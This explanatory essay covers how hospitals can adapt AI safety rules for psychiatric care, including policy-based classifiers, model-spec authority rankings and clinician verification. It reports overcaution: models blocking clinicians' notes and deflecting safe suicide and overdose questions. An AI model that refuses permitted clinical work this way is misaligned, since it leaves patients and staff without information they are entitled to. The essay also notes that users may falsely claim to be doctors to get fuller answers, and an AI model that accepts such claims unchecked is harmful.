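A hospital usually can't retrain its supplier's model, but it can add a classifier that follows the hospital's own rules. Most classifiers learn what counts as harmful from labelled examples, so changing the definition means collecting new examples and training again. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which Farinhas and colleagues compared with MindGuard, the hospital can change the rules by editing a written policy. The *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) explains that the model reads the policy along with the text, reasons about how the policy applies and returns a label.

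OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard comes in two sizes, and anyone can download either. The larger one fits on a single H100, a data-centre graphics card, according to its model card, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, so a hospital could run it without sending patients' notes to an outside company. In *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, OpenAI recommends this type of classifier for nuanced subjects, for developers who have few labelled examples, and for tasks where a good explanation matters more than speed, a description that psychiatric notes fit well.

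A hospital with a note-writing tool and a patient app might start with three rules:

1. Staff records: label a note "allow" if it reports a patient's suicidal thoughts, self-harm or drug use, or reports that the patient denies them. Direct quotations from the patient don't change the label.
2. Messages from patients: label a message "crisis" if it suggests current suicidal thoughts, a recent attempt or a possible overdose. Label it "unclear" if it might be a metaphor or refer to the distant past. Neither label ends the conversation.
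3. Replies to patients: label a reply "block" if it gives a method of self-harm, an amount that would cause harm or advice on hiding self-harm from others. Label it "allow" if it gives warning signs, dangerous drug combinations, the instructions on a packet or steps to take in an emergency.

The application would then show a helpline or the poison service if the label was "crisis", and the assistant would ask what the patient meant if it was "unclear". If the label was "block", the model would rewrite the reply without the dangerous detail, which should turn a bad answer into a safe completion.

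The first rule covers the phrases that got Müller's notes blocked, but Azure would still have blocked the notes unless Microsoft had also turned off its own filter.

These classifiers classify only the text they receive, so for the first rule to work, the application must use the login to add that the writer is a member of staff. They also make mistakes where the policy is vague. A patient who accidentally took two doses of an antibiotic has arguably had "a possible overdose", and the classifier may label their message the same way as one from a patient who has just swallowed a bottle of sleeping pills. The hospital would have to add examples of both.

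Classifiers trained on large sets of labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard even when it has a good policy, as OpenAI acknowledges in Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*. In the therapy conversations, the specially trained MindGuard raised less than half as many false flags as gpt-oss-safeguard. Help Net Security also reports that reasoning takes more time and computing power. A short delay matters to a patient waiting for a reply in a live chat, though it hardly matters for a discharge summary.

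The classifier's stated reasoning can also be wrong. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) lists hallucinated reasoning among the safety challenges the company observed. Even a sensible explanation may not show a clinician why the classifier blocked a note.

According to Help Net Security, OpenAI often launches a new model with stricter policies and adjusts them as it learns how people use it. A hospital that filtered notes this way would lose the most important ones in the first few weeks. It should instead let the classifier label notes for a month without blocking any, and have psychiatrists check the labels. Whenever it edits a rule, it should retest the classifier on the whole set of notes, since changing one rule can affect how the classifier applies the others. Even if a few hundred harmless notes pass without a wrongful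 block, a busy department could still lose notes regularly.

### What the Model Spec lets a hospital change

The model can still refuse requests even if a hospital has its own classifier. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how OpenAI wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by authority. Root rules are fixed, and only OpenAI can set the system rules below them. Instructions from the developer, here the hospital or the company that built its assistant, come next, followed by the user's instructions. Guidelines rank last, and the model can set them aside when the context calls for it.

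In the 2025 edition, OpenAI uses self-harm instructions as an example of a request that could do harm, and wrong medication doses as an example of a model's own error. It also states that some categories of request require "refusal or safe completion", so it officially allows partial answers as well as refusals.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI published a new edition of its Model Spec that organises the rules around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the two editions and finds the order of authority fundamentally unchanged.

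The "red-line" principles haven't changed either. One is that people should have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information. That surely includes the signs of an overdose, so ChatGPT would fall short of OpenAI's commitment if it refused to describe them. However, OpenAI makes this commitment only for its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT. It encourages other developers to follow it but doesn't require them to, so a health assistant built on the same model could give a bare refusal without breaking the rule.

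The Model Spec change most relevant to professional users is to the value of care, which includes following relevant professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A new section explains how the model should use earlier conversations and other context to understand what someone wants. Professional norms require a psychiatrist to record suicidal thoughts in detail, so a model that follows the Spec has good reason to write a note that does this. A hospital can strengthen the case by explaining in its instructions to the model who uses the tool and why.

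For drug questions, the passages about human agency matter most. In an extract that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI asks the model to consider how a user might respond to hearing about overlooked consequences or having a chance to think more carefully. But the model shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision already made. This comes quite close to harm reduction for someone who has decided to take a drug, because the model can argue against the plan and still give safety advice. It also gives the model more room to push back than "inform, not influence", the earlier instruction that Sam Nelson's parents blame for their son's death.

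The passage doesn't settle whether to give an amount. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so are little help with difficult cases, and the painkiller question is a difficult case that needs an example. Constantin reports that OpenAI also admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A hospital therefore has to test the model instead of relying on the document.

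### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for its Claude models. Mowshowitz contrasts it with the Spec because it emphasises character and virtue over rules of action. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic tells Claude to point users to emergency services or basic safety information when a life is at risk, even if the operator instructs otherwise. This is stronger than OpenAI's red line because it also covers assistants that other companies build. Anthropic also lets Claude give users more latitude on questions about maximum doses if there is good evidence that they are doctors, but warns that people may pose as doctors.

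In December 2025, Anthropic reported that its newest models had refused fewer than one in 1,000 harmless requests related to suicide and self-harm. The later Claude Opus 5 refused more often in *HealthBench-Psych*, including some requests from clinicians. The two tests used different questions, so the higher rate doesn't show that Claude got worse. But a hospital can't assume that a supplier's low average will hold for its own staff.

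Google's guidelines for the Gemini app rule out instructions for suicide and other self-harm, including eating disorders, and instructions for buying illegal drugs. Like safe completion, they concern the content of the answer. They don't require a model to withhold suicide statistics, yet the version of Gemini tested in McBain's study deflected even most of the safest questions. A model can be much stricter than its developer's published rules, so reading the rules won't show how strict it is.

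### Checking that a user is a clinician

All these rules would be easier to apply if the assistant knew who was asking. Any user of a public chatbot can type that they are a doctor, and this unverified claim may be worse than having no evidence of who they are.

Suppose that, among the 1,000 people who ask the consumer chatbot about a dangerous dose, 20 of the 950 harmless ones are clinicians and say so, and ten of the 50 who would do harm falsely say the same. A third of the 30 people who claim to be clinicians would then do harm, compared with 5% of everyone who asks. The claim is evidence of lower risk only if a larger share of harmless users than of harmful ones make it. A chatbot known to give clinicians fuller answers would attract more false claims, so the claim would become weaker evidence over time.

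A hospital already checks its staff, so it can require a work login and tell the model in the developer's instructions that every user is a clinician. The model can't verify this, but under the Spec those instructions have more authority than anything a user types. The responsibility then falls on the hospital, which knows whom it employs and can investigate misuse. Microsoft asks for much the same before it relaxes its filter for clinical tools.

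A supplier could also verify clinicians itself. OpenAI already allows its system rules to vary with characteristics of the user, such as age, and could treat professional status the same way. It would need to check more than a licence number, because many professional registers are public and anyone can copy a number from one. It would also have to decide how to treat unlicensed people whose work involves these questions, such as peer workers at a needle exchange. If only doctors and nurses qualify, some of the people with the best practical knowledge of drug use will keep getting the public version.

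Verifying that a user is a clinician should change how an assistant answers questions about doses more than how it responds to distress. Clinicians can be suicidal too, and they have easier access to medicines than most people. If a verified pharmacist asks what dose of a drug is toxic, the assistant should normally answer. But if the pharmacist has just written that they can't face another shift, the assistant should ask about that first.
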